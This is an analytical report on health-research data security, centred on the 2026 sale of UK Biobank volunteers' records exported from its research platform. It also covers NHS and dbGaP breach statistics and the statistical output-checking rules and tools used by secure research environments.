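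UK Biobank now has one strong incentive to offer, which is access to its research platform. In *UKB-RAP*, a notice about reopening the platform, it promised access only to researchers and institutions that had met their obligations, including deletion. It also planned to ask a lead person at each institution to confirm what had happened to old data. This may work well with a university that wants to resume ten active projects, but it gives UK Biobank little leverage over an institution whose only project ended in 2018. The incentive had also barely been tested by 13 November 2026, when Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform was still waiting for official approval to reopen.

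### Audits of organisations holding NHS data

NHS Digital, which used to supply health records from England's National Health Service, sent auditors to organisations that held its data. The investigative reporter Esther Oxford examined the auditors' reports for the *BMJ* in 2022. According to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022), she found that hundreds of organisations, including drug companies, universities and NHS bodies that commission care, had breached their data-sharing agreements over seven years. The auditors classed some breaches as "high risk", including ones at GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London.

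In one high-risk case, local commissioners let Virgin Care, a private healthcare company, have identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. Virgin Care kept the auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data. NHS Digital could not get the data deleted, even though it knew who had them and had a team trying to inspect them.

None of the organisations lost access because of the breaches. NHS Digital preferred to help them correct the problems, and its spokesperson argued that cutting off data could harm patients, because commissioners would be unable to arrange services and clinical trials might never deliver their benefits. These are serious reasons, but they make the threat of suspension less believable. UK Biobank, by contrast, could close its platform to every researcher in April 2026 without interrupting anyone's medical care, although the closure greatly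 disrupted research.

An organisation can be in breach without having leaked data, so hundreds of organisations in breach does not mean hundreds of leaks. Turning the total into a rate would require knowing how many organisations the auditors visited and how they chose them. If they first visited the organisations that worried them most, breaches would be more common among those organisations than among data users in general.

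The audits show that a data holder can find many breaches by going to look for them. Before an audit, a university with poor controls may believe that it is complying and so have nothing to report.

### Violation rates at dbGaP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a much more reassuring figure for dbGaP, its archive of genetic data. According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, it had approved 42,292 requests for data by 1 July 2018 and identified 38 violations of its policies, or about one for every 1,100 approved requests.

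The earlier review of dbGaP had put the rate at about 1%, but it divided by the number of studies, whereas NIH divided by the number of requests. Many researchers can request data from the same study, so the tenfold difference doesn't necessarily mean the archive became ten times safer. To estimate the chance that a particular copy will leak from either rate, NIH would also need to know how many copies existed, how long people kept them and how many leaks it had missed.

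The 38 cases also include mistakes by people who supplied data to the archive. In one case from NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), an institution submitted a dataset that still included someone who had withdrawn from the study. The institution discovered the error itself, but 49 approved users had already downloaded the data. NIH, which counted this as a single case, asked all 49 to destroy their copies and every analysis based on them, and confirmed that they had.

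NIH deserves credit for publishing a list of cases with the action taken on each, which lets outsiders see what its total includes. Its rate still counts only the violations that NIH knew about. NIH has since tightened its reporting rules. COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024) describes a requirement for developers who work with the data to report violations and unauthorised releases within 24 hours of becoming aware of them, and to follow up within three business days. NIH should therefore learn of known incidents sooner, but the 24 hours start only once someone has noticed the incident.

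Moving genetic data to cloud platforms gives data holders another way to find problems. *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research* describes Kids First, an NIH-supported resource whose platforms monitor how people use the data. Kids First also tells users to report accidental releases, presumably because a platform cannot monitor everything users do after they log in.

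### What the comparison supports

These records cannot be used to calculate how many times safer a secure environment is than licensed download, because they count different things. NHS Digital's auditors counted organisations that had broken their agreements, NIH counted policy violations, and Rocher counted copyright notices. Dividing any of these counts by the number of users and comparing the result with a figure from an RDC would give a precise-looking but almost meaningless number.

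The users also differ. ONS trains and tests researchers before admitting them, and does not let them connect from abroad. UK Biobank has supplied data to researchers in 60 countries, and for most of its history it did not require the training it requires now. Some organisations that received NHS data were buying healthcare rather than doing research. If users of UK Biobank and NHS data made mistakes more often, their backgrounds and training would be part of the reason.

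Differences in the data they hold can make either system look worse. Secure environments often contain records too revealing to send out, so a single extraction could do more harm than the loss of a typical licensed file. UK Biobank is an exception because it sent out detailed health records that many other data holders would have kept in a secure environment.

Leaks are also easier to detect in one system than in the other. Anyone can search GitHub, so journalists, campaigners and academics have all helped to expose leaks there, but no outsider can search for figures that an ONS researcher copied into a notebook at home. This makes licensed download look worse than it otherwise would. But most licensed copies are on private computers, where neither the public nor the data holder can look, and this makes licensed download look better than it is.

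The case for secure environments is much stronger when it rests on how particular accidents happen. A researcher who has never had the data file cannot upload it with her code or forget to delete her copy. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the move away from downloads the most important of UK Biobank's changes because the old model was "built on trust". The Oversight Committee expects the GitHub problem to disappear once the data are only on the platform.

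A platform can still leak data if it lets researchers take out files without checking them. Until it closed in April 2026, UK Biobank's platform blocked downloads of the original data files but allowed researchers to download what they described as results. A researcher could have accidentally downloaded a notebook containing a few participants' records this way. The three offers of data for sale that April also involved the platform, so keeping data on it had not stopped people determined to remove them.

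UK Biobank offers the best chance of a fair comparison because it has provided the same volunteers' data both by download and through its platform. Counting leaks before and after 2024 would not be enough, since old downloads can surface on GitHub years later and UK Biobank now searches for them every day. But its analysts can trace some leaked records to the project that received them. If they published, for each exposed file, whether the project had downloaded its data or worked only on the platform, outsiders could count the leaks from each system. Outsiders would also need to know how many projects had used each system, and for how long.

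## How records were taken from UK Biobank's platform in 2026

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace where people sell to one another, offered UK Biobank volunteers' records for sale. UK Biobank believes the records came from its Research Analysis Platform, which had replaced most data downloads two years earlier. The public record of the case is unusually detailed because UK Biobank's Oversight Committee published a 55-page report on it in June.

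The committee had close ties to UK Biobank, although BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* calls it independent. Three of its five members were UK Biobank trustees, and the other two sat on UK Biobank's information governance committee. Its secretary was UK Biobank's general counsel, who had helped to run the response and was among the executives interviewed. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, and it criticised UK Biobank for telling the board and the volunteers too slowly. Still, the main source on this incident is UK Biobank's account of its own failure.

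### What the platform blocked and what it let through

UK Biobank originally built the platform because the complete genetic sequences of all 500,000 volunteers were too large to download, not to stop leaks. Wellcome, a medical research charity, gave UK Biobank £20 million for it in 2019, and the platform opened to all researchers in September 2021. They could analyse the sequences only there, but they could still download questionnaires, measurements and health records. According to the committee's history of the project, the early work concentrated on keeping out unapproved people, not on preventing downloads.

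In August 2024 UK Biobank finished marking the files it supplied as non-downloadable, including those already in thousands of project workspaces. Researchers still had to download their results to publish them, so the platform let them download files they had made. UK Biobank's policy and training forbade them to pass off participants' records as results, but neither people nor software inspected the files before they left the platform.

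The platform does not let researchers download the original table with one row per volunteer. But if a researcher deletes a column and saves the rest under a new name, the platform treats the new file as her own work, just as it would a table of averages, and lets her download it. The committee believes the people behind the listings did something like this, since it says they modified the data before exporting it. The company that ran the platform monitored it for unusual downloads, but could alert UK Biobank only after a file had been downloaded.

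UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until an airlock was in place. It did not apply the same condition to the health records already there. It spent much of that year specifying an automated airlock, because it estimated that a manual one would need more than 80 full-time staff. That is about one for every 350 researchers it later emailed about the closure. UK Biobank began looking for suppliers in February 2026, two months before the listings came to light.

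### The tip-off and the listings

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu. Staff opened an investigation within an hour. Over the next three days they reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers, most of whom offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download free. Three listings appeared to offer participants' records.

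UK Biobank keeps a record of the codes that stand for volunteers in each project's data, so even a screenshot of a few rows could be enough to trace a listing to a project.

One seller advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers, including their diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced them to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate researcher not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login to export the data and then put them up for sale.

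The lead researcher of a project at Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing, saying that a temporary employee, also unregistered, had entered the platform through a registered researcher's account. That listing was so vague that UK Biobank had to ask a contractor to obtain a sample before it could trace the data.

Under either explanation, it is unclear whether the registered colleagues knew. They were approved researchers who broke the rules if they lent their logins, but if the logins were stolen, their only mistake may have been choosing a weak password.

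The remaining listing advertised code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot of records, which UK Biobank traced to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The lead researcher there contacted the seller, examined the dataset on offer and reported that it was not the one supplied to the project. UK Biobank analysed a copy and found that it had supplied those data to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained why the listing showed records from one project while the seller offered data from another. One person may have collected files from several research groups, or researchers may have been passing them around, but these are guesses.

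UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and its collaborator, the China-Japan Union Hospital, though it may reconsider when the investigation ends. By June it had also banned Second Xiangya and Tongji, for a total of four hospitals. The government had named three institutions in April.

On 25 April a second anonymous email accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis, of using participants' records without permission. UK Biobank could not link the sample it received to any particular project. But it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University and demanded an explanation from the university.

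### From the tip-off to the closure

UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April. It told the government on 20 April and its full board the next day. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings and set up automatic searches for new ones.

On 23 April a minister announced the incident in the House of Commons. UK Biobank had begun shutting down the platform at 10:45 that morning, which ended every analysis still running. It then emailed 28,582 researchers and told them to expect access again in early May. Some replied that they might miss thesis deadlines or could not finish funded projects on time.

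Many volunteers heard the news from the media first. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to tell them before the minister spoke, and it could not then email everyone on the same day. It sent its last batch of letters on 7 May. By 22 May, 158 people had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw, about as many as had done so after the earlier reports on Chinese researchers' access.

In its public summary of the report, UK Biobank says it "identified" the offers at the end of April. In its timeline, the committee dates the discovery to 14 April and credits the anonymous researcher. The outside expert thought UK Biobank might never have known about the offers without that researcher.

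### What the committee could not verify

The committee warned that its account relied heavily on statements from the hospitals and lead researchers, which UK Biobank had little opportunity to check. It did not know who the sellers were working for, if anyone, or who stood to gain. The hospitals' explanations may be true, but the hospitals had an obvious interest in blaming a student or a temporary worker rather than a senior researcher.

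The committee believed that nobody had bought the data. Figueiredo (2026), in *Biobank's volunteer health data breach prompts UK data protection inquiries*, reported the government's more cautious statement that there was no evidence of any purchases. The cautious version is better supported because the sellers were evidently willing to share data. The lead researcher in Beijing examined one seller's dataset, and UK Biobank's contractor obtained participants' records connected with another listing, though both were investigating. Xianyu only carried the advertisements, and sellers could deliver files through other channels, including an online storage service, so removing the listings would not have removed those files.

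The evidence on deletion is just as indirect. At Second Xiangya, an authorised researcher confirmed that the person responsible had been told to delete the data, but not that they had done so. Tongji Hospital reported that it had inspected every storage device the temporary employee had used, but UK Biobank did not inspect them itself.

It is also uncertain whether all three sellers exported data from the platform. UK Biobank believes they did, and may be correct, but the public evidence is mostly the lead researchers' word, which is missing in the Beijing and Shanghai case. The committee gives no date for any of the exports. The Second Xiangya project had been running for several years and had already downloaded data to its own computers before the platform became the default, so a seller with access to those computers would not have needed the platform.

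Logs of activity on the platform could settle this. By June UK Biobank had obtained archived logs going back to mid-2024 and begun reviewing them, but it warned that they might be incomplete. A logged download that matched a listed dataset would confirm the committee's account. If the Second Xiangya data came from an old copy, that listing would count as a failure of licensed download.

The logs might also show how many other people did the same thing without advertising it. The committee acknowledged that "a number of institutions" might have downloaded participants' data from the platform despite the policy, but it gave no figure. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* objects that UK Biobank published the report without an analysis of how many people had used the download function, and for what data.

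The most important criticism of the report is that it gives much less detail about how many records left the platform than about UK Biobank's response. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the investigation comprehensive, and its account of the response is very detailed, down to the number of emails sent each day. But the three listings reveal only people who tried to sell records openly, on a site where a stranger noticed them. A researcher who exported the same table to work on it at home would have broken the same rule without posting a listing.

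medConfidential also argues that the report is incompatible with what UK Biobank had told the NHS's data advisers. It concedes that too little is public to show exactly how, so that accusation remains unproven.

### Reopening and the new checks

UK Biobank plans to reopen the platform in stages. Collins wrote in a notice to researchers that they would return from September but could not download results at first. Manual checks with limited capacity would follow later in 2026, and automated checks by early 2027. Every project would get an extra six months as compensation.

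The platform stayed closed through September. On 14 September, one researcher asked whether people could at least continue their analyses on the platform without downloading the results. On 22 October, according to Caixin, Collins announced that an independent cybersecurity company had confirmed the platform met the security requirements. UK Biobank still needed approval from the government and from the bodies that control the health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a meeting on 16 December about the "staged reopening", but it does not report that anyone has regained access.

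The target date for automated checks has also moved. Collins had earlier promised them for around the end of 2026. The committee's report gave early 2027 in its summary and April to June 2027 in an annex.

The new controls do more than check results. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* says that no data will leave without passing through an airlock, and that similar controls will stop uploads from untrusted sources. Without upload controls, someone could bring in a list of named people to match against the records, or software that disguises records as something else.

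Another measure is a limit on the size of the files researchers can export, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*. This would help against someone removing everything at once, but a table of 500,000 rows, each with a seven-digit code and a four-character diagnosis, takes up only about 6.5 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photo. A limit low enough to block such a table would also block many legitimate charts.

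The committee was too optimistic in expecting that, once output checks were in place, an incident like this "should no longer be possible". An airlock inspects files, but a screenshot does not have to pass through it. The Beijing listing and MUMDATA's training materials both contained screenshots of records. A checker would not have stopped someone from photographing the screen with a phone, but might have stopped the bulk files, which were far more dangerous.

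### Regulators and government

The ICO said on 24 April that it was making inquiries. Five days later its criminal investigators separately contacted UK Biobank to find out whether anyone other than UK Biobank had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section covers obtaining or selling personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them, so a prosecution would have to treat the de-identified records as personal data. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a published finding by early December.

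In its statement to the Commons, the UK government (2026) promised new guidance on controlling data from research studies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) followed on 2 July and sets out how organisations should make genetic data available to approved users. The committee also expected the department to publish guidelines for secure data environments, the NHS's term for platforms of this kind, and recommended that UK Biobank's platform meet them.

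### Did a secure environment fail?

UK Biobank described the platform as a secure and controlled environment and forbade researchers to remove records from it. The committee's report also says that UK Biobank followed the Five Safes. A volunteer who read this would reasonably have assumed that the platform worked like the one at ONS. Anyone who credits secure environments for their published rules when nothing goes wrong should also count it against them when people break those rules and take data.

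The Five Safes claim is weak evidence either way, because the framework sets no minimum standard. Under "safe outputs", according to the report, UK Biobank reviewed researchers' publications. It was reading these papers after the files behind them had left. ONS checks files before release, yet both organisations can say they have safe outputs.

The report adds that the platforms that today's secure data environments are based on did not exist in 2012, when UK Biobank started sending out data. That may be true of cloud platforms able to serve tens of thousands of people, but by then ONS and Statistics Denmark had spent years running smaller secure environments that kept the data inside.

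The missing airlock supports the view that this was never a proper secure environment. To use Green and Ritchie's comparison with libraries, UK Biobank had stopped lending most of its books and had put security tags on them, but it let readers take photocopies out without checking them. UK Biobank itself did not expect the platform to be ready for NHS England to assess as a secure data environment until the end of 2027, which also supports this view.

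If people reclassify every platform that leaks as insecure, secure environments will have a perfect record by definition. Excluding UK Biobank's failure is still fair, because its platform's lack of an airlock was documented before the incident, and NHS England had already made one a condition for receiving doctors' records. But the same test has to apply to platforms that have not leaked, so anyone who excludes UK Biobank's failure on these grounds must also exclude the years without leaks at every other platform that lets results out unchecked.

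The defence also covers only the export of data. At Second Xiangya and Tongji, if the lead researchers are right, an unapproved person gained access to the platform before anyone exported anything, and an airlock would not have prevented that. Ritchie identified the same weakness in Statistics Denmark's remote access in 2005. UK Biobank has added multi-factor authentication, which normally requires a code as well as a password, but a colleague willing to share a password can share the code too.

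Green and Ritchie concluded instead that researchers need training in data management. Training might persuade registered researchers not to lend their accounts, but it could not have reached the two people blamed for the sales, because UK Biobank trains the researchers it registers and had never registered those two. UK Biobank had also made training compulsory for users of the platform in 2024, so if the colleagues did lend their logins, the existing course did not stop them.

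UK Biobank's quick response may well have prevented sales, but by the time it heard about the listings, its access rules had been broken and the sellers already had the records. Some scientists still saw the episode as a success. John Danesh, an epidemiologist at Cambridge whose team uses the data, told the Science Media Centre that UK Biobank's "swift and robust response" had reportedly prevented an attempt to breach its access rules. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data in England, was "profoundly concerned" and wrote that people who share their data rightly expect accountability when things go wrong.

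The platform worked as designed in the narrow sense that it blocked the release of the original files and allowed the release of files that researchers had made. The fault was in the design, which lacked a part that UK Biobank was already trying to buy.

The platform in this incident is best classified as a secure environment without output checking. The incident is strong evidence that a rule against exporting records will not stop a determined person if nobody checks the files, and some evidence that it is hard to verify who is using a remote platform. It provides very little evidence about how often records get past a working airlock.

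### Break-ins from outside

Some news outlets reported that someone had hacked UK Biobank, and its staff asked for corrections. Their objection was reasonable, because the sellers seem to have used valid logins rather than defeating the platform's security. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because UK Biobank considered an unregistered person using someone else's account to be an outsider, whether or not the account holder had helped.

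The committee treated hacking as a separate risk. It noted that states and others had attacked a number of healthcare organisations, and it recommended an external review of UK Biobank's systems. It did not name those organisations, so its remark does not show whether any of the attackers got into a secure research environment.

Output checks would offer limited protection against such an attack. They cover files that researchers ask to have released, but an attacker who gained control of the servers might copy the data directly, without making a request. The users who attacked Australia's remote server sought this kind of control.

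The evidence that insiders can get microdata past a working check is also indirect. Statistics Denmark has penalties for transferring microdata, which suggests that the agency thinks this can happen.

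## How results are checked before release and how often checks miss something

UK Biobank's platform did not check outputs when the sellers obtained their files, but most other secure environments do so routinely. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, contrast secure facilities, where staff review every output by hand, with licensed downloads, which have no output controls. Operators have published detailed rules for these checks but very little about how often the checks fail.

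### From request to decision

The researcher chooses which results she needs outside the system and applies the disclosure rules to them. Under the Honest Broker Service's *HBS Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), which cover health and social care data in Northern Ireland, staff reject any output that breaks the rules or is hard to understand, and the researcher must correct and resubmit it.

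The researcher also has to give the checker enough information to judge the result. A table of weighted percentages, for example, doesn't show how many people are behind each figure. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) advises data services to ask for statistics rather than whole papers, which take longer to read and may still omit the counts. The guide draws on a meeting of 20 people from 15 organisations, so it is a good source on how checkers work, though it contains few numbers.

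At ONS, two independent checkers review every output, according to *Early Adopters* by DARE UK, a programme that funds technology for TREs. At some other services, the second checker sees only outputs that the first has passed. Green and colleagues prefer this because it saves time, but they acknowledge that it could make the second checker over-confident.

Checkers first need to make sure that a file contains no microdata, which can be in unexpected places. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Hjemsendelse af analyseresultater* (2025), the Danish health data agency's rules for releasing results, warns that the log of an analysis may list a few records from the dataset. Program code can also contain personal data, for example when a researcher writes an instruction to exclude a patient of a certain age with a certain rare disease. The agency bans password-protected files and limits the type and size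 of files, partly to stop users from exporting large amounts of microdata by mistake.

Many services also check whether the results fit the approved project, but Green and colleagues doubt that checkers can tell. They know of two cases in which researchers requested results outside their projects, and both were on obviously different subjects. If a project on low pay produced figures on housing, a checker would struggle to argue that the figures were out of scope.

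The procedure assumes that researchers are not disguising records as results. Green and colleagues call this assumption reasonable and supported by good evidence, but they wrote before UK Biobank's records appeared for sale in 2026. The people behind those listings apparently did disguise records as results, although no checker was in place. Checkers who make this assumption will be better at catching careless mistakes than deliberate theft.

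### Minimum counts

The most common rule is a threshold, which allows a count to be released only if it is at least a minimum set by the data holder. If a table gives the total income of a group of two, either person can subtract her own income to learn the other's, whereas in a group of three she learns only the sum of the other two. Three is therefore the theoretical minimum, but Sundhedsdatastyrelsen requires five because nobody can take account of every table that others have already published. ONS uses ten by default. The Department for Education says that ten is high enough to protect a range of datasets and easy for staff to check.

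Hiding a small count does not help if readers can work it out from the rest of the table. In one of Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's examples, a row contains 43, 9 and a hidden value, followed by a total of 56, so the hidden value must be 4. The Department for Education prevents this by requiring researchers to recalculate the total without the hidden value, which in this example would make it 52. For data on children in need of social services, researchers may instead have to hide the next smallest number as well.

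A large count can also reveal private information about people. If a table shows that all 30 pupils in a group have a criminal record, anyone who knows that a particular pupil is in the group learns that the pupil has one. Statisticians call this class disclosure. ONS normally makes researchers hide cells of 0% or 100% in such tables, unless both checkers agree that the result was inevitable, such as a count of zero five-year-olds with degrees.

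### One firm that dominates a total

Business data need a further rule, because one firm may account for most of a total. Suppose a region has 12 breweries with combined sales of £100 million. The largest sells £80 million, the second largest £15 million and the other ten £5 million between them. The total meets a minimum of ten firms, but the second largest brewery can subtract its own sales and conclude that the largest sells at most £85 million, close to the true figure of £80 million.

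Statisticians commonly use two tests for this. Let *X* be the total and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on the firms' contributions, from largest to smallest.

- The dominance rule blocks a total if the largest *n* firms contribute more than *k* per cent of it: *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ > (*k*/100) × *X*.
- The p-per-cent rule blocks a total if the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's figure to within *p* per cent: *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁.

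With *n* = 1 and *k* = 75, the brewery total fails the dominance rule because one firm contributes 80%. With *p* = 10, it also fails the second test, because the remaining £5 million is less than 10% of £80 million.

Green and colleagues report that some checking processes cannot handle every rule, and that some data providers are not concerned about certain rules. Services typically leave out dominance rules. An approved output has therefore passed the tests the service applies, but those tests may not include the one that matters for a particular table.

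### Regressions and graphs

Regressions are usually safer than tables because each coefficient summarises many people. The exceptions are regressions with too few people, or with a category that contains only one person. Suppose a researcher regresses pay on job title in a school with one head teacher. If the baseline is £32,000 and the coefficient for head teachers is £48,000, readers can add the two and learn that the head earns exactly £80,000.

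The Department for Education requires regressions to have more than ten degrees of freedom, meaning that the number of observations must exceed the number of estimated coefficients by more than ten. A model with 14 coefficients and data on only 15 people would fit the data so closely that its results might nearly reproduce individual values. Checkers also question regressions that use only categories to predict the outcome, since these can amount to a table of averages.

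The checker has to look at the numbers behind a graph. A plot of residuals, the gaps between a model's predictions and the actual values, usually has one dot per person, so ONS discourages it and may ask for a description in words. Maps that mark individual data points need the department's permission. A chart file may also contain its source data, and the ONS officer checks for that separately.

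A maximum often belongs to one person, however large the dataset, so the department suggests releasing it only if at least ten people share it. At least ten people must also fall between one published percentile and the next. A researcher who wanted to publish every percentile from 1 to 99 would therefore need data on around 1,000 people.

### Two safe averages that reveal a salary

Each of these rules applies to one result at a time, but two results that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as the nursery's two tables were. Averages carry the same risk. Suppose a researcher releases the average pay of 12 staff at a clinic, which is £30,000. Three months later, a journal referee asks her to exclude part-time staff. Only one of the 12 works part-time, and the average for the other 11 is £29,000. Both averages meet a minimum group size of ten, but anyone who has both can calculate that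 the part-time employee earns £41,000.

Anyone with both papers can now calculate that person's pay:

(12 × £30,000) − (11 × £29,000) = £360,000 − £319,000 = £41,000

Colleagues who know which woman works part-time can now work out what she earns. This is called differencing, and it can happen without the researcher or the referee intending it.

Rounding helps if it is coarse enough. If both averages were rounded to the nearest £1,000, the person's pay could be from about £29,500 to £52,500. Another solution is to refuse results from samples that are nearly the same. The Department for Education does this for successive regressions, whose samples must differ by at least ten observations. A similar rule for averages would have blocked the second figure, but it would also stop researchers from publishing many harmless corrections.

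The checker can apply such a rule only if she knows about the earlier result. That is feasible within one project if the service keeps good records. It is much harder if another team published the first average from the same data two years earlier, or if the clinic printed it in an annual report.

Some services used to check outputs twice, quickly when researchers wanted to share early results and more thoroughly before publication. Researchers mostly kept to the two stages, although they regularly presented uncleared final results in public by mistake. Green and colleagues now recommend a single check by default, because services have tightened the first check so much that they in effect do the work twice. Quick early release is also less important with remote access than it was when researchers had to travel to a secure room. If a service does use a quick first check, Green and colleagues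 suggest that it skip differencing altogether. ADR UK reported that ONS has moved to a single clearance level.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Ritchie and Green's *Frameworks, principles and accreditation in modern data management* contrasts two ways of applying these checks. A rules-based service enforces its threshold on every table, while a principles-based service starts from the same threshold but lets researchers appeal if a result is important and demonstrably safe.

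Most British TREs take the second approach. A researcher who wants to release a count of six from the school data has to persuade the Department for Education that the number identifies nobody, even when combined with published statistics, and that it is essential to her research. The department warns that its decision can take longer than an ordinary clearance.

The main argument for fixed rules is that junior staff can apply them quickly and treat everyone equally. Green and colleagues reply that every rules-based service makes informal exceptions anyway, so it still needs trained staff, and its exceptions are harder to justify because the grounds for them aren't written down. That seems right, and even written rules can be unclear. For data linked to university records, the department's policy tells researchers to suppress averages based on seven or fewer people but elsewhere gives seven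 as the minimum, so a checker can't tell from the policy whether to release an average based on exactly seven.

Green and colleagues warn that relying on checkers' judgement can lead to over-protection, because a checker faces more blame for releasing something harmful than for blocking something harmless. They dismiss the worry that checkers favour certain researchers, saying there is little evidence of it. But their guide also reports no clear agreement on which measurements services should collect, so there may be little evidence because few services have looked for it.

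Exceptions also make it harder for outsiders to audit a service. If a strict rule banned counts as small as six, anyone who found one in a published paper would know that something had gone wrong, but in a principles-based system the data holder may have approved it.

### What operators have measured

The most useful figures come from OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing NHS records. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 output-checking requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Monthly requests rose from fewer than 10 in 2021 to more than 40 by late 2022.

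| What the Bennett Institute measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Files in a typical (median) request | 5 |
| Requests from a typical (median) project | 2 |
| Requests answered within 2 days | 49% |
| Requests answered within 7 days | 91% |
| Reviews that took less than 10 minutes | About 55% |
| Reviews that took less than 30 minutes | About 95% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 75 requests. These figures describe the workload well but don't measure the accuracy of the checks. A ten-minute review of five files might mean that the files were simple and the checker experienced, or that the checker was in a hurry. The Bennett Institute gave no refusal rate, though it hoped to learn which kinds of output most often needed changes.

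ONS runs a much larger service. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) lists about 1,900 active researchers and around 800 projects, but these counts don't show how many outputs staff checked or refused. ONS's *Service updates* reports that clearance took close to 15 working days on average during one busy period. Waits that long make researchers more tempted to copy figures from the screen.

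A refusal rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how well researchers prepare their requests. A rate of 20% could mean that checkers are vigilant or that the service trains researchers poorly, while a rate of 1% could mean that researchers prepare excellent requests or that checkers miss problems.

Disagreement between checkers would be more informative, and any service where two people check independently could measure it. Suppose the first checker finds problems in 40 of 1,000 outputs, and the second finds problems in 35, including 28 of the same 40. The second checker has caught 70% of the problems the first one found. If she caught 70% of all problems, and that came to 35, there were 50 in total. Together the two checkers found 47, so about 3 got past both.

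This estimate would probably be too low because it assumes that a problem missed by one checker is no harder than average for the other to spot. A differencing problem that depends on another team's paper, for instance, would probably escape both. Still, the estimate would let outsiders gauge how many problems are missed without relying on complaints after publication.

Green and colleagues say there is good evidence that researchers make mistakes when they try to protect their own results. This is a strong argument for having a second person check them. They find little evidence so far on whether a disclosive output would do serious harm.

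### Small counts in published papers

Published papers are another place to look for missed disclosures, because anyone can read them. *Errors in Tables* (2022) corrects a study of breast reconstruction after mastectomy in the United States. Two tables, one of them in the online supplement, contained cells with fewer than ten patients. Under the guidelines for using the data, the authors should have removed those cells. The paper came out in August 2021 and the correction in April 2022, so the small counts were public for more than eight months.

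The authors, the journal's editors and its reviewers all failed to stop the tables from being published. Nothing in the correction suggests that anyone identified a patient. It also doesn't name the data holder or mention a check before release, so the case can't be counted as a failure of output checking in a secure environment.

One correction also isn't enough to show how common the problem is. A researcher could estimate that by choosing a dataset with a clear rule about what can be published and reading a random sample of the papers that used it. American hospital records from the Healthcare Cost and Utilization Project would be suitable, because users must not publish counts of 10 or lower. *The impact of septicemia occurring during hospitalization for renal transplantation procedures* explains this rule and replaces such counts with the letters "DS". The researcher would need to look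 for small counts that were left visible and try to work out the hidden ones from totals and percentages.

Researchers can buy these records, so such a study would measure how well people follow the rule without a checker. Repeating the study with papers from a secure environment would show how much difference the checker makes, provided the operator disclosed which exceptions it had approved.

### Checking a sample afterwards

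A few secure environments check only a random sample of outputs or limit how much researchers can take out. Green and colleagues think this may be sensible if money is very short, but say nobody knows how effective it is.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers release 10,000 outputs a year and 100 of them reveal something they should not. A service that checks a random one in ten after release will examine about 10 of those 100, which will already have been released, and miss the other 90. If the service instead checked every output before release and its staff caught only 80% of the problems, it would stop 80 of them.

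Spot checks are better at finding people who repeatedly break the rules. If a researcher sends out ten bad files, there is about a 65% chance that the sample will include at least one of them. Spot checks may also deter people if the service is willing to impose penalties like those in Denmark. But they do little to prevent a single serious leak, such as one file that contains every patient's record.

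Sundhedsdatastyrelsen relies partly on finding problems after files have been released. Its automatic limits block some files, but its breach procedure applies to files that have already left the system. The institution must delete the file, confirm the deletion and explain what happened. As with licensed download, the weakness is that the agency has to take the institution's word that no copies remain.

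### ACRO and SACRO

Software can do some of the routine checking. ACRO is a free tool that researchers run inside the secure environment. To make a table, the researcher types a version of the usual command that begins with "acro". The tool makes the table, checks it against limits the data holder has set and flags any cells that fail. The researcher can have it blank those cells and recalculate the totals, or ask for an exception and explain why.

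The wider system, SACRO, then shows the results to a human checker with the problem cells highlighted. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, explains that the system sorts statistics into classes with similar risks, so it needs far fewer rules than there are kinds of output. A pie chart and a table of counts, for example, belong to the same class because they reveal the same information. *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* gives human checkers the reasons for the rules in each class and advice on judging exceptions.

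The early version of ACRO had a serious gap. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) reports that it did not check for differencing across tables, partly because data holders often had no clear rules for it. It would have passed both averages from the clinic. A computer could eventually do this check much better than a person, since it can compare a new table with thousands of old ones.

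Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish TRE, tested SACRO on files from past projects that its staff had already checked. It reported that the tool was as accurate as a human checker at highlighting possible problems. That is encouraging, but the report by Smith and colleagues doesn't give the number of files, false alarms or misses. Agreement with past human decisions also can't show that the tool is safe, because it may miss the same problems the humans missed. A better test would be to plant known problems in a set of outputs and count how many the staff and the software each find.

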